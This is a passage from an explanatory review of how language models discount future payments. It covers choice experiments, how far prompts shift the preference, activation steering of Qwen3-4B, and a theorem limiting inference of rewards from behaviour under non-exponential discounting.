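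The results at 20 and 50 years are more informative because both payments arrive within the horizon. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began choosing differently depending on the order of the options, which suggests that they weren't comparing the payments. Claude Opus 4.7 took the larger sum almost every time in either order, so the evidence against it is weak. Moving the later payment to three years while keeping a five-year horizon would distinguish between the two explanations.

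Without any deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year payment 96% of the time. Waiting doesn't require much patience. The $20,000 would have to grow by about 18% a year to reach even $100,000 by the later date, so any model with a lower discount rate should wait. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year payment 62% of the time overall, but 100% of the time when that payment was presented second and 23% when it was presented first.

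### How far a prompt shifts the answers

The order of two options can change a model's answer, and an explicit instruction might change it more. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of instructions on 12 models in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*. They gave each model a numbered list of eight choices between payments of about 20 cents, some weeks apart, and asked for the number of the first choice in which it would take the later payment. They converted the answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, then compared the average factor when the prompt told the model to be future-oriented with the average when it told the model to be present-oriented. The two averages could differ by at most 0.33.

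Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both trained to reason before answering, came close to that maximum. They also favoured sooner payments when asked to imagine a disaster and later ones when asked to act as a finance minister. GPT-4o discounted more steeply, not less, when told to be future-oriented. None of the 12 models responded to being told it was a person living in Iran, the USA or Europe.

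GPT-4o's answers were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compare it to a random number generator. In the 2025 experiment with $1,000, however, its answers had followed a smooth hyperbola. The difference in format is a likely reason. The $1,000 experiment asked for one comparison at a time, while Mazyaki and colleagues had the model work through a list and report a single number. A model that misread the list would seem to have an odd time preference. Grok-3, by contrast, gave the same answer in every trial, which could mean either that it has a firm preference or that the prompt did not affect its answer.

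A shift close to the maximum suggests that a model understood the question, but it also means that one sentence in the prompt largely determined the answer. Patience measured under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to patience under another. If a company asks its assistant to favour long-term results, a user might be able to undo this with a single instruction. Designers should measure time preference under the prompts the system will receive, including attempts to change that preference.

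### Steering the preference from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried to shift the time preference of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 by changing its activations, the numbers that a neural network passes from layer to layer. They first looked for the layers that affect the choice, partly by running pairs of prompts with different time horizons, copying activations from one run into the other, and measuring how much this moved the model towards the other answer. The results of this and other methods pointed to the upper half of the network's 36 layers. The activations there are ordered by time horizon, from seconds to centuries, so the model represents the deadline even when the deadline doesn't affect its choice.

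To steer the model, the researchers took 300 pairs of short-term and long-term answers that contained no explicit words about time. They averaged the activations for each kind of answer at one layer, subtracted the short-term average from the long-term one, and scaled the resulting vector to a standard length. While the model ran, they added α times this vector to the activations at a chosen layer. A positive α should make the model favour the long term, and a negative α the short term.

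On 20 test prompts, the best setting raised the probability of the long-term answer relative to the short-term one by a factor of about 3.4, averaged per token. The strongest effects came from layers 19 to 22, but a simple classifier identified the short-term or long-term orientation most accurately at layer 26 (99.2%). The layer where a preference is easiest to detect is therefore not necessarily the best place to change it.

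The researchers also steered the model's answers to 13 open questions, such as how to handle a major organisational challenge. Another language model scored these answers from −10 (short-term thinking) to +10 (long-term thinking). Steering moved the average score by up to 2.7 points towards the long term and 5.7 points towards the short term. Pilot runs with α at 60 produced incoherent text.

This is weak evidence of control over time preference. Nobody checked the scores against human ratings, and they were based partly on counts of words associated with the short or long term, so a change of vocabulary could account for some of the shift. The direction may also mix patience with other things. One training pair contrasts "firefighting and troubleshooting" with building culture and capability, which differ as much in management style as in time. The tests also don't show whether steering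 changes k or stops the model from choosing payments that miss a deadline. Finding out would require repeating the money and deadline tests with steering switched on.

### What behaviour can't reveal about rewards

In all these experiments, the experimenter sets the sums and the dates. An overseer watching a model at work knows neither its time preference nor the rewards it pursues. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer those rewards from behaviour, but Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that this inference has a basic limit.

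Suppose, for example, that an agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t) and can either take 8 now or go on a trip. An observer sees its choices but not its rewards. The trip might pay nothing at first and 12 one step later, or it might pay 6 immediately and nothing later. The agent values the trip at 6 in both cases, so it behaves the same way, even if it sometimes picks the worse option at random. But the two cases lead to different recommendations if the observer applies a more patient standard, with γ = 0.9. If the trip pays 12 later, it is worth 10.8 and the agent should go. If it pays 6 immediately, the agent should take the 8. More observations of the same choice can't show which recommendation is right.

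Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity exists in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps. For any reward function, another produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The exception is when γ equals the ratio between the agent's first two weights, which is 0.5 in the example. Even then, the ambiguity returns in at least some environments, because after two steps the agent's weight is 1/3 and the exponential weight is 1/4. The theorems cover naive, sophisticated and precommitted agents that choose with some randomness. They hold even if the observer has unlimited data and knows the agent's discount function, how random its choices are, and how the environment works.

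The problem arises when an observer applies the inferred rewards with a different discount function. It doesn't arise for an exponential agent judged by its own γ. The result also doesn't prevent an observer from predicting a hyperbolic agent in the same environment while the agent's preferences stay the same.

Skalse and Abate wrote about learning what people want, but the mathematics applies to any agent that fits their assumptions. Two models could therefore behave identically in an environment and then diverge when a developer makes both more patient. In the example, the agent that expects 12 later would switch to the trip, while the one that expects 6 at once would keep taking the 8. A developer who changes a model's patience by steering, prompting or retraining can't rely on its earlier behaviour to predict the result, and has to test the model again.

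An observer who assumes the wrong discount function may also misjudge the rewards, a case the paper leaves for later work. In its main example, an agent with discount weights of 1/(1+t) can buy a gym membership (reward −1), exercise one step later (−16), and enjoy the benefit a step after that (+30). A sophisticated agent foresees that it would skip the exercise, so it never joins. An observer who assumed the agent was optimal and discounted exponentially with γ = 0.9 would conclude that the benefit was worth less than about 19.

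Varying the environment can reduce the ambiguity. If the overseer delays only the start of the trip, by one step, the agent values the trip at 4 if it pays 12 at the end and at 3 if it pays 6 on departure. The agent would therefore choose the trip at different rates in the two cases. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work that combined observations from several environments in this way, though for agents that discount exponentially.

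### From the training discount to the measured preference

None of these studies varied a model's training discount and then measured its time preference, so a designer can't learn from them how one affects the other. Comparing existing language models would reveal little, because most training frameworks set γ to 1. If the models in these studies were also trained with γ = 1, the discounting in their answers must come from something else, such as the human text they were trained on or the wording of the questions.

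The 2026 study's closest comparison is between Qwen3-4B and its later version, which have the same size but different training. As the horizon grew from six months to five years, Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year payment more and more often, while the later version stayed near 50% at horizons of one to five years. Training can therefore change how a model responds to time, but the two versions differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in their choices to a discount function.

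In a direct test, researchers would train several copies of one model on the same tasks with different values of γ, with more than one run at each value. They would then give every copy the money questions, the reversal test and the file-conversion task. They would have to choose the time step carefully, because a discount per token, like the one that shortens reasoning, has no fixed equivalent in months. A copy trained with a per-token discount might write shorter answers and still wait just as long for money. If the copies differed on the file-conversion task but not on the money questions, answers about money would be a poor measure of the training discount's effect.
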